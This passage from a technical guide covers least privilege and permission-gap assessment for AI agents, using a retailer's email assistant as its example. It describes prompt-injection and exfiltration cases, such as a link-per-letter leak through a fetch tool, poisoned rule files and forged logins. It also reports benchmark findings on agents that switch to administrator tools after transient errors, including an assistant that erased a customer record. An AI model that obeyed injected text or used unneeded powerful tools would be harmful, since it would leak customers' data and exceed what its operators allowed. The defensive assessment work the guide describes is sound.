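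A result like this is a reason to treat a path as less urgent if the agent uses the same model and mode. It doesn't justify deleting the path, because an attacker can keep adapting after a fixed set of scenarios has failed, and the retailer may switch to a cheaper model next year.

### Tracking where data came from

A monitor can track where data actually goes while the agent runs, whereas a flow graph shows only where it could go. The monitor labels each tool result, for example as "private" or "written by an outsider", and passes the labels on to whatever the agent produces from that result. When the agent tries to send something out, the enforcement point checks its labels. The agent can therefore still use a path that looks dangerous in the graph when no private data travels along it, which is often the case.

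Willison describes how Anthropic uses a narrow form of this in Claude's `web_fetch` tool. The tool could open only addresses that the user had typed, that a web search had returned, or that were linked from pages it had already fetched. If instructions on a hostile page led the model to add private data to an address, the tool would not open it, whatever the model had decided. Ayush Paul found a hole in the rule about links. He built a site with a link for each letter of the alphabet and got Claude to spell out the user's name, home city and employer by following them. Anthropic has since closed the hole by stopping the tool from following links on fetched pages, so Claude can't use it to browse from page to page.

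A general rule against sending private data after reading untrusted input blocks more legitimate work than a narrower one. A model mixes everything in its context, so a monitor often can't tell which source a particular sentence came from. The cautious solution is to assume that everything the model has read may have influenced everything it writes afterwards. But the retailer's assistant starts every conversation by reading a stranger's email, so the rule would stop it from even telling customers when their own parcels will arrive.

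On AgentDojo, the monitor FORGE stopped nearly all attacks with rules about where arguments came from, but the agents also completed about a quarter fewer ordinary tasks.

More specific labels would block less legitimate work. The retailer could label each record with the customer it belongs to and allow an email to contain only its recipient's data. This would stop one customer from getting another's details by asking for them, which rule 4 permits because the reply goes to the address on the requester's own record. The retailer would also have to change every tool that returns customer data to label its results.

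Language models could also judge whether each piece of data needs to leave. In AgentRaft's tests on its office agent, using three models as judges instead of one added about 0.9 seconds and 4,900 tokens per request. That overhead is acceptable in a test before release, but high for an assistant that answers thousands of emails a day. The judges can also make mistakes, and nobody would check their verdicts by hand at run time.

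The retailer could avoid much of the tracking by handling each customer in a separate session and having `lookup_customer` return only that customer's record. A customer who wrote a hostile message could then obtain only their own data. The system would have to confirm the customer's identity through a login, since anyone can forge an email's sender address. The retailer would still need to cut the edge from `lookup_customer` to `fetch_url`, because a hostile web page could otherwise collect the session's one record.

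## Permissions the agent does not need

The assistant can call `purge_customer` at any time because the default decision is allow, even though the data thefts in the retailer's flow graph don't involve it. If the assistant's work never requires erasing a customer's record, the tool belongs to the surplus, R \ N. To find the surplus, the assessor needs N, the set of actions the task requires, which is the hardest of the four sets to determine because no file lists it.

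### The permission gap in Android apps

An Android app declares the permissions it wants, such as access to the camera, in a manifest file. *Automatically Securing Permission-Based Software by Reducing the Attack Surface* (Bartel, Klein and colleagues, 2012) uses the term "permission gap" for the permissions that an app declares but doesn't use. In its example, an app has permission to use the internet and the camera but contains no camera code. An attacker who takes over the app through a flaw in one of its libraries can take pictures and send them out. Without the camera permission, the same flaw would do less damage.

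Their tool, COPES, finds the gap in four steps:

1. It analyses the Android framework, the layer through which apps reach the phone's resources, and records which permissions each method checks.
2. It lists the framework methods that the app's code calls.
3. It combines the two lists to get the permissions that the app requires.
4. It subtracts these from the permissions that the app declares.

The table is a simplified version of their worked example, with four methods and two permissions.

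| Method | Checks p₁ | Checks p₂ | Does the app call it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| e₁ | Yes | No | Yes |
| e₂ | Yes | No | Yes |
| e₃ | No | No | Yes |
| e₄ | No | Yes | No |

The app calls nothing that checks p₂, so it requires only p₁. If its manifest declares both, the gap is {p₂}.

*Static Analysis for Extracting Permission Checks of a Large Scale Framework* (Bartel, Klein and colleagues, 2014), an extended paper, reports surplus permissions in 129 of 1,421 apps, or 9%. Its detailed results list 94 of 742 apps from an alternative market and 124 of 679 from the official one, a total of 218, or 15%. The totals differ because the 2012 introduction gives 35 instead of 124 for the official market. Most of the affected apps had only one surplus permission.

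The analysis reads code without running it, so it can overstate what an app needs. Bartel and colleagues compared their table of the permissions each method needs with one other researchers had built by testing. The tables agreed on 552 of 671 methods, and the code analysis listed extra permissions for the other 119. Some extras came from irrelevant code, such as debugging routines, but others were real requirements. One method, for example, needs permission to read the phone's state only when it receives the voicemail number, a case the tests had missed. Code analysis therefore tends to give an upper bound on the permissions needed, and testing a lower bound.

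### Why an agent's code doesn't show what it needs

Bartel and colleagues began with 3,386 apps and discarded 1,965 that used reflection or dynamic class loading. These features let a program select code while it runs, so the researchers' method can't determine what such an app will call. The same problem applies to every tool call an agent makes, because the model selects the call at run time and the agent's code runs the same loop whether the user wants a summary or a refund.

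*Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) describes the model as representing all possible programs at once. It adds that the agent's access policy comes from a user who may know little about security, not from a developer.

The permissions an agent needs also change from task to task. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) describes a coding assistant connected to GitHub with a broad access token, which lets it call roughly 40 tools on any repository the user can access. Of those tools, 16 can make changes. Summarizing one repository's open issues takes only two read-only tools, but the next task may be to fix a failing build, which requires writing code.

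If N(t) is what task t needs, the agent's overall need is the union over all the tasks it is meant to do:

N = N(t₁) ∪ N(t₂) ∪ …

An agent whose reach R exactly equals N has no surplus overall, but it still has a surplus of R \ N(t) during each task t. In the GitHub example, the surplus includes every tool that can write while the agent is only summarising issues.

The Android method still works for the programs behind an agent's tools, because their code is fixed. In *Permissions on the Loose*, Yeboah-Duako and Datta (2026) applied a similar analysis to 789 applications on AWS Lambda, Amazon's service for running small functions in the cloud. On average, the applications had 418.75 permissions and needed 1.55. Wildcards, which grant whole groups of permissions at once, caused most of the excess. When they reran functions from several of the applications with only the permissions the analysis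 had identified as necessary, the cut caused one failure, because the analysis had missed a call made through third-party code.

The retailer could analyse the program behind `lookup_customer` in this way and discover, for instance, that its database account can write as well as read. The analysis would show which permissions the tool needs, but not whether the assistant needs the tool.

### Removing one permission at a time

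Need can also be tested by taking a permission away and seeing whether the task still succeeds. Shi, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Aletheia*, do this for the rule files that coding agents read from a repository, such as `AGENTS.md`. In their running example, a developer asks an agent to rename a function, and the project's rule file contains an instruction to upload an archive to an outside server first. Aletheia tests the file as follows:

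1. **Extract the permissions.** A language model translates the rule file into a list of permissions, each with an operation and a resource. The upload instruction produces three: read the archive, run the transfer program and connect to the server.
2. **Run the task with all of them.** The agent works in a sandbox that allows every permission on the list, plus a fixed baseline for ordinary work such as editing the source code.
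3. **Remove one permission.** Aletheia builds a new sandbox from the original list without that permission.
4. **Check that access really fell.** It compares the operations that the two sandboxes allow.
5. **Rerun the task.** The project returns to its initial state, and the agent gets the same request and the same rule file. It still reads the upload instruction, but the sandbox blocks the connection.
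6. **Compare the test results.** Both versions of the code go through the same functional tests, which check the new name and the function's behaviour.

If both versions pass and access fell, the permission was unnecessary for that task, and Aletheia flags the rule file as suspicious. It then restores the permission and removes the next one, so a file with three permissions takes four runs. In symbols:

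Unnecessary(p) ⇔ Pass(Y) ∧ Pass(Y₋ₚ) ∧ A(C₋ₚ) ⊊ A(C)

Y is the code from the full run, and Y₋ₚ is the code from the run without p. A(C) and A(C₋ₚ) are the operations that the full and restricted sandboxes allow, and ⊊ means that the restricted sandbox allows strictly fewer.

Someone other than the rule file's author has to choose the baseline and the tests. Otherwise an attacker could write in the rule file that the task isn't complete until an upload has finished, and the upload would count as necessary.

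#### When permissions overlap

Step 4 matters because removing a permission from the list may not change what the agent can access. Suppose the list also includes permission to read the whole project folder, which contains the archive. After Aletheia removes the permission to read the archive, the agent can still read it through the folder permission. The two sandboxes are identical, so a second pass doesn't show whether the agent needed the archive.

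Removing the folder permission instead reduces access only to the folder's other files that are outside the baseline. The agent can still reach the archive, which has its own permission. An assessor should therefore record which operations the agent can no longer perform, not just which permission was removed.

#### Results and limits

Aletheia flagged all 314 rule files that contained attacks and 3 of 85 benign ones (3.5%). On average, testing a benign file took about 44 seconds and cost about $0.22.

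The evaluation used the same small Python task, renaming one function, and the same model, GPT-5.5, for every file. The task requires so little access that almost any additional permission is unnecessary, so the perfect detection rate is less surprising. The low false-alarm rate also depends on the sample, because Aletheia can't flag a file whose permissions all fall within the baseline.

A permission that is unnecessary for the tested task may be needed for another. For example, an agent doesn't need permission to publish a package when it renames a function, but it does when it makes a release. A flagged file may describe an optional step that the project's developers want, so it isn't necessarily malicious.

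An assessor also can't simply remove every permission that the test finds unnecessary. An agent with two editing tools, for example, can lose either one but not both. A failed run doesn't prove that the agent needs the missing permission, because the agent may have chosen a bad plan or run out of turns. Shi and colleagues count only successful pairs of runs as evidence. An assessor should repeat failed runs and then test all the planned removals together.

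### Agents that choose the stronger tool

An agent can start using a surplus permission by itself, without an attacker. In an Android app, a surplus permission is more or less harmless until someone attacks the app, because the app's own code never uses it.

*When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) tests how often agents use higher-privilege tools when standard ones would do. Its 544 scenarios cover eight fields, including healthcare, education and databases. Each scenario gives the agent one request, five turns and six tools, any of which can complete the task. Three of the tools are standard and three have higher privileges, such as an administrator's override. The first call to each standard tool returns a temporary error, such as "service unavailable", but a second call succeeds. The higher-privilege tools always work.

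In one scenario, a user asks the agent to enrol a student in a biology course. The agent tries the standard enrolment tool, gets a temporary error, and immediately switches to an administrative tool that bypasses the checks. It could have tried again or used either of the other two standard tools.

Yang and colleagues counted a scenario as over-privileged if the agent used a stronger tool before it had tried every standard one. Six of the eleven models did this in more than 30% of scenarios. The rate was 64.9% for Qwen3-8B, a small open model, and below 10% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5.

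Errors had a large effect on how often GPT-5.2 chose a stronger tool. It did so immediately in 5 scenarios, after trying one standard tool in 13, and after trying two in 35. Training also changed the rate, but only when it addressed privileges directly.

| Training | Model | Rate before | Rate after |
|---|---|---|---|
| To refuse harmful requests | Ministral 8B | 68.8% | 62.5% |
| To refuse harmful requests | Qwen2.5 7B | 50.4% | 60.7% |
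| To prefer weaker tools | Qwen3 8B | 64.9% | 27.0% |

Training against harmful requests made the first two models refuse far more of them, but didn't teach them to choose the less powerful of two permitted tools.

In *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026) reran the scenarios on eight models. They tried telling the agent to use the least privilege necessary, labelling each tool with its privilege level and a cost from 1 to 10, and doing both. They also counted every use of a stronger tool, including uses after the agent had tried all three standard tools once. These later uses were avoidable too, because any standard tool would have worked on a second call.

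| Model | Stronger tool too early, no guidance | Same, with both | Stronger tool at any point, no guidance | Same, with both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 56.6% | 16.2% | 70.4% | 63.4% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 38.4% | 2.9% | 77.2% | 39.3% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 18.6% | 0.9% | 62.9% | 51.3% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 18.0% | 1.7% | 87.3% | 57.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.7% | 0.0% | 16.0% | 2.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.5% | 0.9% | 7.9% | 3.3% |

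Kimi K2.5 looks fairly careful by the original measure but used a stronger tool in 87.3% of scenarios. On several models, labels alone mostly delayed the switch to a stronger tool, while labels combined with the instruction prevented more switches. Labels about response times, which are unrelated to privilege, didn't help any model. Claude had low rates, but it often reported the errors and stopped, so it completed only 19.9% of the tasks without guidance.

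These rates don't predict how often agents misuse tools in ordinary work, since the scenarios are simulated and every standard tool fails once. In runs without errors, Qwen3-8B used a stronger tool in only 8.1% of scenarios. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 also have successors, which may behave differently. But real services fail too, and a brief outage is enough to make some agents use a permission nobody expected them to use.

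*FORTIS* (2026), another benchmark without attackers, identifies further triggers. Models chose a tool that acts on many resources when they could have used a narrower tool several times. They also chose a more powerful tool because the narrower one lacked an optional feature. The retailer's assistant could make a similar mistake if a customer asked it to delete an old phone number. It has no tool for editing records, but it has one for erasing them, so it might erase the customer's whole record.

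### Estimating need from usage logs

Many organisations infer what an account needs from what it has used. According to *Secure IAM on AWS with Multi-Account Strategy* (2025), Amazon's IAM Access Analyzer shows when each policy was last used and can generate a new policy from a user's recent activity, though that policy may be too strict. In *Automatically Reducing Privilege for Access Control Policies*, D'Antoni, Ding and colleagues use the access history to compute a more restrictive version of an existing policy.

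A policy based on logs can grant too many permissions or too few. *Minimizing Privilege Assignment Errors in Cloud Services* (Sanders and Yue, 2018) describes a balance between the risk of granting too many and the effort of correcting a policy that grants too few. *Mining Least Privilege Attribute Based Access Control Policies* (Sanders and Yue, 2019) measures both errors in policies generated from 4.7 million AWS log events.

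Rare but legitimate actions cause most of the difficulty. Suppose the retailer receives four valid requests a year to erase a customer's data, at random times. The chance that a log covering T years contains none of them is e^(−4T):

| Length of the log | Chance that it contains no erasure request |
|---|---|
| 1 month | 72% |
| 3 months | 37% |
| 12 months | 2% |

A reviewer with only a month of logs would probably conclude that nobody needs the erasure permission. Erasure requests may cluster, for example after a data breach, which makes the quiet periods longer. Collecting logs for a year reduces the error, but the agent keeps its unneeded permissions for that year. It is quicker to ask the people who do the work which unusual cases they handle, such as year-end corrections, recalls and legal requests.

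An agent's logs can also overstate the permissions it needs. A conventional program mostly makes the calls its code requires, so its log is close to a lower bound on what it needs. An agent's log shows the tools the model chose, which the task may not have required. If the agent switches to an administrator's tool whenever a service fails, that tool will appear in the log regularly, and a policy generated from the log will permit it. The log may also contain actions that an attacker caused. The assessor should therefore check a sample of calls to each powerful tool to see whether a weaker one would have worked.

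### Deciding about `purge_customer`

Rule 5 no longer matches anything, but it is good evidence that its author didn't want the assistant to erase customers. The assessor still needs to check whether the work has come to depend on the tool since the rename.

Suppose last year's log contains three calls to `purge_customer`. Two followed customers' requests to erase their data. The third was a mistake. `lookup_customer` returned an error for a customer with two accounts, and the assistant then erased one of them. A policy generated from the log would allow the assistant to repeat this mistake.

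The two valid requests show that the company needs a way to erase records, but not that the assistant needs to do it. To check whether it does, the assessor can remove `purge_customer` in a test environment and replay the three messages along with a sample of ordinary ones. For an erasure request, the test should pass if the assistant forwards the request to staff and tells the customer it has done so. The sample should include some temporary errors, since agents tend to choose stronger tools when they encounter them.

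The assessor also has to check that removing a tool reduced the agent's access. If `run_script` can use the customer database's password, removing `purge_customer` changes very little, because a script can still erase records. The retailer would also have to remove that password from the server or take away the account's right to delete.

If the tests pass, the retailer can disconnect the tool and add a narrower one, such as `request_erasure`, which only opens a ticket for staff. There are only four requests a year, so the extra work is negligible. The assistant also can no longer resort to erasing data when another tool fails.

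### When narrow permissions get in the way

Critics of narrow permissions argue that they disrupt useful work, and that people respond by approving everything or turning the controls off. As some evidence for this, Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa cite one vendor's report that users of its coding agent approved 93% of permission prompts. That figure doesn't show how many approvals were careless, since most of the requests may have been reasonable. But a person who approves nearly every prompt may miss a rare harmful one.

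Help Net Security's *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* covers a survey of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers. Only a quarter chose explicitly defining what an agent may do as one of their two main controls on AI, making it the least popular option. Raghu Nandakumara of the security company Illumio attributes this to a fear of disrupting the workflows that made the agent useful. Organisations plan to restrict the agent once they understand it better, "but that day rarely comes". Illumio has a commercial interest because it sells products that restrict access, but his explanation is plausible.

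The objection is strongest when a restriction affects something the task uses. On AgentDojo, for example, FORGE's rules kept agents from completing about a quarter of their ordinary tasks. The trimmed Lambda functions suggest that removing a tool the work doesn't use avoids this problem. The retailer can therefore remove `purge_customer` with little risk, but a tight limit on `lookup_customer` would need much more testing because almost every reply depends on that tool.

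Nandakumara recommends starting with the agent that can reach the data whose loss would harm the organisation most. The team lists the three or four things the agent needs to do and limits it to those. This gives a usable first estimate of N, which the team can correct when a legitimate request fails. The correction has to be quick, because if restoring a permission takes a week, people will ask for broad ones from the start.

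Temporary permissions are another compromise. Under the proposal in *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning*, an agent starts with a small baseline and can obtain more within limits set by its owner. Each extra permission expires and draws on a budget while the agent holds it. The price rises as the agent approaches a forbidden combination, such as the lethal trifecta. With φ as the share of the combination that the agent has already acquired or is requesting, the multiplier is:

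s = 1 / (1 − φ)

Having one of the three properties gives a multiplier of 1.5, and having two gives a multiplier of 3. The system always refuses the third. A property counts until the session ends, even if the agent gives the permission back, because what the agent has read remains in its context.

The model would see these prices when it plans. The experiments with privilege labels suggest that this won't be enough by itself, but the proposal also has a separate component that enforces the limits. Nobody has yet tested the whole scheme.

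The retailer could adopt the expiry dates without the prices. If the team needs `run_script` for a migration, it can grant the permission for two weeks. If everyone then forgets about it, the permission lapses, and the worst result is a failed script that somebody has to ask about.

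## Confirming, ranking and re-checking the gaps

The assessor has so far found most of the retailer's gaps by reading rules, schemas and logs, and any of them could be a mistake. For example, the payment provider may already cap refunds, or a firewall may stop the script server from sending email. Someone has to make a harmless test call and record what happened before a suspected gap counts as a finding.

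### Confirming a gap

The test takes place in a sandbox with a copy of the agent's policy, made-up customers, a test mailbox and a payment account that holds no real money. The sandbox needs its own credentials so that a mistake can't affect live systems. For each suspected gap, the assessor does the following:

1. Describe the forbidden result without naming a tool.
2. Write down the expected decision before making any call.
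3. Make an ordinary call that should succeed, to check that the sandbox works.
4. Send the test call straight to the enforcement point, without the model.
5. Record the decision and the rule or default behind it.
6. Look for the effect itself, for example in the test mailbox.

Step 4 leaves out the model because its choices vary from run to run. If the enforcement point permits the call, the gap exists whether or not the model would make it today. Later tests with the model help show how urgent the gap is.

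For the retailer, the record might look like this:

| Test call | Expected | Decision | Did it execute? |
|---|---|---|---|
| `send_email` to an address not on the record | Deny | Deny | No |
| `run_script` with a script that emails the same address | Deny | Allow | Yes, the message arrived |
| `issue_refund`, 499.99, twenty times to one customer | Deny after the first few | Allow | Yes, 20 payments |
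| `purge_customer` on a made-up record | Deny | Allow | Unknown, the call timed out |

The first row shows no gap in rule 4, and the next two rows confirm gaps. For the last row, the assessor has to check the database, because a call that times out may still have erased the record. *ToolFence* (Li, Cao and Xiao, 2026) describes a monitor that accounts for this by recording each call's outcome as committed, not applied or unknown. While the outcome is unknown, the agent can't reuse the permission it used for that call.

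### Attempted, permitted and executed actions

An agent attempts an action when the model proposes the call. The enforcement point permits the action by letting the call through, and the action executes when it takes effect. A permitted action may still fail to execute because a service is down, and an action on an unchecked route can execute without being permitted.

Suppose the assessor sends the retailer's assistant 100 hostile emails. The model attempts the attacker's refund 20 times, the enforcement point permits 2 of those attempts, and the payment provider rejects 1 of the 2. The attack success rate is 20% if the assessor counts attempts, 2% if they count permitted attempts, and 1% if they count completed refunds. The 20% describes the model and the 1% describes the whole system, so one product's 20% can't be meaningfully compared with another's 1%.

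Shaw (2026), in *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation*, audited a benchmark that counted an attack as successful whenever the agent used the attacker's chosen tool, whatever the arguments. Users' own tasks often required the same tool, so an agent that ignored the attack and completed the user's task could count as compromised. On 258 recorded attack runs, this method gave a success rate of 21.7%, while checking the arguments in the same recordings gave 1.2%.

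The benchmark had also failed to deliver 39 of its 43 hostile instructions, yet it counted those runs as attacks. It had reported a 62.8% attack success rate against Llama 3.1 8B, a small model. In Shaw's corrected version, the model opened the hostile content in 41 of 43 attacks and followed none of its instructions. The attacks were fixed in advance, so an attacker who adapts to the model might still succeed.

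Shaw's replacement rejects a scenario before it runs if there is nowhere to insert the hostile text, if the agent would never read it, or if the test could never record the attacker's goal as achieved. It also saves every call with its arguments and result, along with the layer that blocked it, if any. An assessor can then distinguish an attack that a defence stopped from one the agent never attempted.

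A low rate can also mean that the agent barely used its tools. *How Adversarial Environments Mislead Agentic AI?* (2026) treats such agents as untested. Only 8 of Llama-3's runs (1.8%) used the tools enough to count as a real test, and 7 of those fell into the trap.

A success check can be too narrow as well. In *Beyond Attack-Success Rate*, Owiredu-Ashley (2026) tested a defence that removes dangerous tools from the agent's list. The benchmark's attack success rate fell from 40% to 0%. But in one run the agent, which no longer had an email tool, invited the attacker's address to a calendar event and put the message in the invitation. The benchmark missed this because it checked only for an email. Step 1 of the procedure avoids this mistake.

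Refusals complicate the count further. The ASB benchmark counts an attack as successful once the agent calls a harmful tool, even if the agent also refuses. *Threat-Preserving Representation Sensitivity in Agent-Security Benchmarks* (2026) reports that 5% to 28% of ASB's scored successes include a refusal. For a refund, the assessor should count the payment, because a later refusal doesn't reverse it.

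### Testing the tests

Passing tests are reassuring only if they would fail when the policy is wrong. Rule coverage, the share of rules that apply in at least one test, helps check this. So does mutation testing, which deliberately changes the policy and reruns the tests. If no result changes, the tests would also miss the same change made by accident.

Researchers first applied coverage measurement and mutation testing to access control in work on XACML, a standard language for writing access-control policies. According to *A Survey of Access Control Misconfiguration Detection Techniques* (2023), they measured which policies, rules and conditions the test requests exercised. They then borrowed mutation testing from ordinary software, changing policies to introduce typical errors, such as a wrong rule effect (permit or deny). *On-line tracing of XACML-based policy coverage criteria* (2018)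 addresses measuring coverage while the policy engine runs. This is easy with Cedar, because each answer comes with the policies that determined it.

Suppose the retailer has switched its default to deny and corrected the name in rule 5. Its test suite reads a message, looks up a customer, refunds 100, emails a customer's own address, and checks that the policy refuses `purge_customer`. Every rule applies in one of these five tests, so rule coverage is 100%. The table shows the test results when the assessor changes the policy, first with this suite and then with three more forbidden calls added to it: a refund of 500, an email to a stranger and a call to `run_script`.

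| Change to the policy | Do the five tests notice? | Do all eight notice? |
|---|---|---|
| Delete rule 1 | Yes | Yes |
| Raise the limit in rule 3 to 5,000 | No | Yes |
| Remove the recipient condition from rule 4 | No | Yes |
| Switch the default back to allow | No | Yes |
| Delete rule 5 | No | No |

The five tests miss all three changes that make the policy more permissive. No test could detect the last change, because the policy denies `purge_customer` by default anyway. Of the other four changes, the first suite catches one and the second catches all four.

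Kahani and Bagherzadeh (2026) found the same weakness on a larger scale in *Mutation Testing for Multi-Agent Workflows*. They made 1,084 altered versions of ten workflows and tested them with three suites that imitate common practice: a developer's quick checks, a random sample and a set of ordinary tasks. In 177 versions, the change let an agent call a tool that the original forbade. The suites detected only 40% to 56% of these. Detection fell to between 19% and 28% when the change deleted a restriction without granting the tool.

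Ordinary tasks rarely lead an agent to try a forbidden tool, so each forbidden pair of agent and tool needs its own test. A fourth suite included these tests and caught every change, but Kahani and Bagherzadeh had used that suite to decide which changes were detectable. It was also much larger, with 248 of its 403 tests covering forbidden pairs.

Those experiments took 29,601 agent runs. Testing the policy without the model takes far less time. *Text2NGAC* (2026), a system that extracts access-control policies from text, tested its verifier with eight kinds of change in about 18 seconds per dataset. The verifier missed one kind every time, which revealed a faulty check that the team had already released. After the team fixed the check, the verifier caught all eight kinds.

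### Measuring what the agent has in front of it

Even a well-tested policy can leave dangerous tools visible to the model when the task doesn't call for them. Iyer and Babu propose three measures of this exposure. Let V be the set of tools visible at one step and s the set of facts that trusted checks have established so far. Each tool t has a risk level and a set auth(t) of facts that must hold before the agent may use it. The count of visible risky tools, the unauthorised exposure and the risk-weighted surface are:

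AS = number of tools in V with medium or high risk

UE = number of those tools for which auth(t) ⊈ s

WAS = sum of the weights of all tools in V (low 0, medium 1, high 4)

A tool is low-risk if it only reads, medium if its changes are reversible or limited, and high if its effect is irreversible, visible outside or moves money. Iyer and Babu give borderline tools the higher label. The retailer's assessor might choose these:

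| Tool | Risk | Fact required first |
|---|---|---|
| `read_inbox` | Low | None |
| `lookup_customer` | Low | None |
| `issue_refund` | High | The order system confirms the order |
| `send_email` | High | The customer has logged in |
| `fetch_url` | High, because a request can carry data out | Staff have approved the address |
| `purge_customer` | High | Staff have approved the erasure |
| `run_script` | High | Staff have approved the script |

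Five tools are risky, so AS = 5 and WAS = 5 × 4 = 20. When a message arrives, none of the required facts holds, so UE = 5. After the customer logs in and the order system confirms the order, UE falls to 3.

Suppose the retailer removes `run_script` and replaces `fetch_url` with `track_parcel` and `purge_customer` with `request_erasure`. Both new tools have medium risk and require a login. The table gives each measure's value when the message arrives and after the two checks.

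| Configuration | AS | WAS | UE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original tools | 5, then 5 | 20, then 20 | 5, then 3 |
| Replacement tools | 4, then 4 | 10, then 10 | 4, then 0 |
| Replacement tools, each invisible until authorised | 0, then 4 | 0, then 10 | 0, then 0 |

The replacement barely changes the plain count but halves the weighted one. The weighted count also depends on the assessor's risk labels. If the assessor had labelled `fetch_url` low-risk, the original WAS would have been 16.

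An agent with no tools would score zero on all three measures, so Iyer and Babu add two checks against over-blocking. Gold-tool exposure is the share of steps at which the next tool the task needs is visible. Among tasks that require an authorised tool, the over-block rate is the share that fail because that tool never became visible.

The last configuration in the table has such a fault. If a customer writes without logging in, the assistant should reply with a login link, but `send_email` is hidden until the customer logs in. The task needs two tools and only `read_inbox` is visible, so gold-tool exposure is 50% and the task fails. If the test set has ten legitimate tasks and this is the only one blocked, the over-block rate is 10%. A separate tool that can send only a fixed login message would solve the problem.

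Iyer and Babu tested their own method, which shows a risky tool only when it is on the way to the goal and already authorised. The benchmark had 182 ordinary tasks and 100 tools, and the simulated agent obeyed every injected instruction it could. AS and WAS are averages per step, and UE is the average total per task.

| Method | AS | WAS | UE | Attacks that succeeded | Gold-tool exposure | Over-block rate |
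|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All tools visible | 26.00 | 95.00 | 76.16 | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Only tools that can run now | 1.51 | 4.74 | 3.11 | 75% | 100% | 0% |
| Only the next useful tool | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.11 | 25% | 88% | 0% |
| Their method, low risk penalty | 0.15 | 0.23 | 0.00 | 0% | 88% | 50% |
| Their method, standard penalty | 0.18 | 0.34 | 0.00 | 0% | 94% | 0% |

The low-penalty version has the smallest exposure and would look best on the first three measures alone, but it fails half of the tasks that need an authorised tool. It plans the shortest route, which may run through a risky tool that stays invisible.

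The zero attack rate follows from the design, since the agent can't call a tool missing from its list. It also depends on who can establish the required facts. When Iyer and Babu let hostile text forge an authorisation, the rate rose to 25%. An email claiming "I have logged in" must therefore never count as a login. Iyer and Babu wrote the tasks, labels and attacks themselves, so the figures don't predict results on a real set of tools.

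### Ranking the gaps

A single coverage percentage gives every item the same weight. If rules decided 19,994 of last month's 20,000 calls, the retailer could report coverage of 99.97% even if the other six calls were all to `run_script`.

A ranking works better if it starts with whether an outsider can trigger the gap, then considers whether anyone can undo the damage, and then how large the damage could be. For the original policy, it might look like this:

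| Rank | Gap | Who can trigger it? | Reversible? | Size of harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `run_script` runs any script | Anyone who sends an email | No | Everything the server's account can reach |
| 2 | `fetch_url` can carry out a customer's record | Anyone who sends an email | No | Any customer's data |
| 3 | Nothing limits the number of refunds | Anyone who sends an email | Sometimes | Up to 499.99 each time |
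| 4 | `purge_customer` erases any record | Anyone who sends an email | Yes, from a backup | Any customer's record |
| 5 | The database account behind `lookup_customer` can also write | Only someone who finds a flaw in the tool | Yes, from a backup | Any customer's record |

If nobody has tested the backup, `purge_customer` should move up. The order is a starting point, and the finance team may have good reason to put refunds first. Agents also cause damage by mistake, so a destructive tool shouldn't drop to the bottom just because outsiders can't reach it.

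Owiredu-Ashley offers a scale for grading what happened in a test:

| Level | Result |
|---|---|
| 0 | No harmful effect |
| 1 | The agent attempted a harmful action, but a control blocked it |
| 2 | A reversible effect on the user alone |
| 3 | An irreversible effect on the user alone |
| 4 | An effect on another party or shared data |
| 5 | Someone gained new privileges |
| 6 | A chain of increasingly harmful actions |

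In one comparison, a defence that marks untrusted text lowered the attack success rate against GPT-4o mini from 48% to 40%, while the number of runs at levels 5 and 6 rose from one to three. Three runs are too few to show that the defence made severe harm more likely, but they would not be visible from the success rate alone. The scale doesn't measure the extent of the harm, so leaking one phone number and leaking the whole customer database both count as level 4. Three language models also graded the same runs, and their grades closely matched those from the scale's fixed rules, except that all three scored every level 6 chain as level 4.

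### Changes after the review

A finding describes the tools as they were when tested. *MCPEvol-Bench* (2026) compared early and late versions of MCP servers and found that 32.5% of the initial tools had changed and 22.1% were deprecated.

Servers also change the details they publish about themselves. Kraishan (2026), in *Same Name, Different Server*, examined the public MCP registry, which lists 21,643 servers. Of the 8,900 with more than one version, 51.1% had changed their description, packages or network address. In 40.6%, the description or destination had changed while the server's identifiers stayed the same, and 370 servers (4.2%) had moved to a different host under the same name. Kraishan expects that most of those moves were routine, but neither the registry nor the client can distinguish a migration from a takeover.

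Most registry entries are nevertheless stable over a few weeks. Bharti (2026), in *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly*, followed the same registry for 89 days and found that about 12% of entries changed within 30 days, and only 3.3% changed their description. Re-checking the 5% of servers that had changed most often would have caught only about 20% of the known servers whose descriptions changed next, and this method can't cover new servers, which have no history of changes. Bharti recommends checking an entry whenever its hash changes and periodically re-checking the whole registry.

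Both studies cover what the registry publishes, which doesn't include tool definitions. The assessor has to get those from the server, and some changes don't appear there either. *MCP-38* (2026), a list of threats to MCP systems, includes changed descriptions, redirected addresses, altered code and compromised dependencies. Each leaves different evidence:

| Change | Does the tool list change? | How to detect it |
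|---|---|---|
| A tool appears, disappears or gets a new name | Yes | Compare hashes of the list |
| A description or schema changes | Yes | Compare hashes of the list |
| The server moves to another host | Not necessarily | Compare the address |
| Code or a dependency changes | Not necessarily | Compare package hashes, for local servers |
| The service behind the tool behaves differently | No | Repeat fixed test calls |

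*ProbeID* (2026) shows why the last row needs its own check. Its team repeated identical calls to tools on 16 servers over several weeks. Seven tools began to behave differently, although every server still reported the same version number. A changed answer can also come from the test setup. One further tool appeared to change because something had changed on the team's own test machine.

### Pinned manifests

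A pinned manifest is a stored list of reviewed tool definitions. ToolFence gives the agent the ordinary tool catalogue, with descriptions that outsiders may have written, and keeps a separate manifest under the defender's control. The manifest contains each reviewed tool's identity, argument schema and type of effect, and marks the arguments that need checking, such as a payment's recipient.

Before the agent reads any outside content, a language model drafts the task's permissions from the user's request and the pinned manifest. Fixed code then replaces the model's entries for each tool's effect with the manifest's, so a hostile description can still influence which calls the agent proposes but can't create a permission.

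With the model Qwen3-max, ToolFence reduced the success rate of attacks through poisoned tool descriptions from 38.1% to 6.1%. That result is for the whole system, and Li, Cao and Xiao didn't test the manifest separately. A manifest also covers only a tool's definition, so it still matches if a remote server changes the code behind an unchanged schema.

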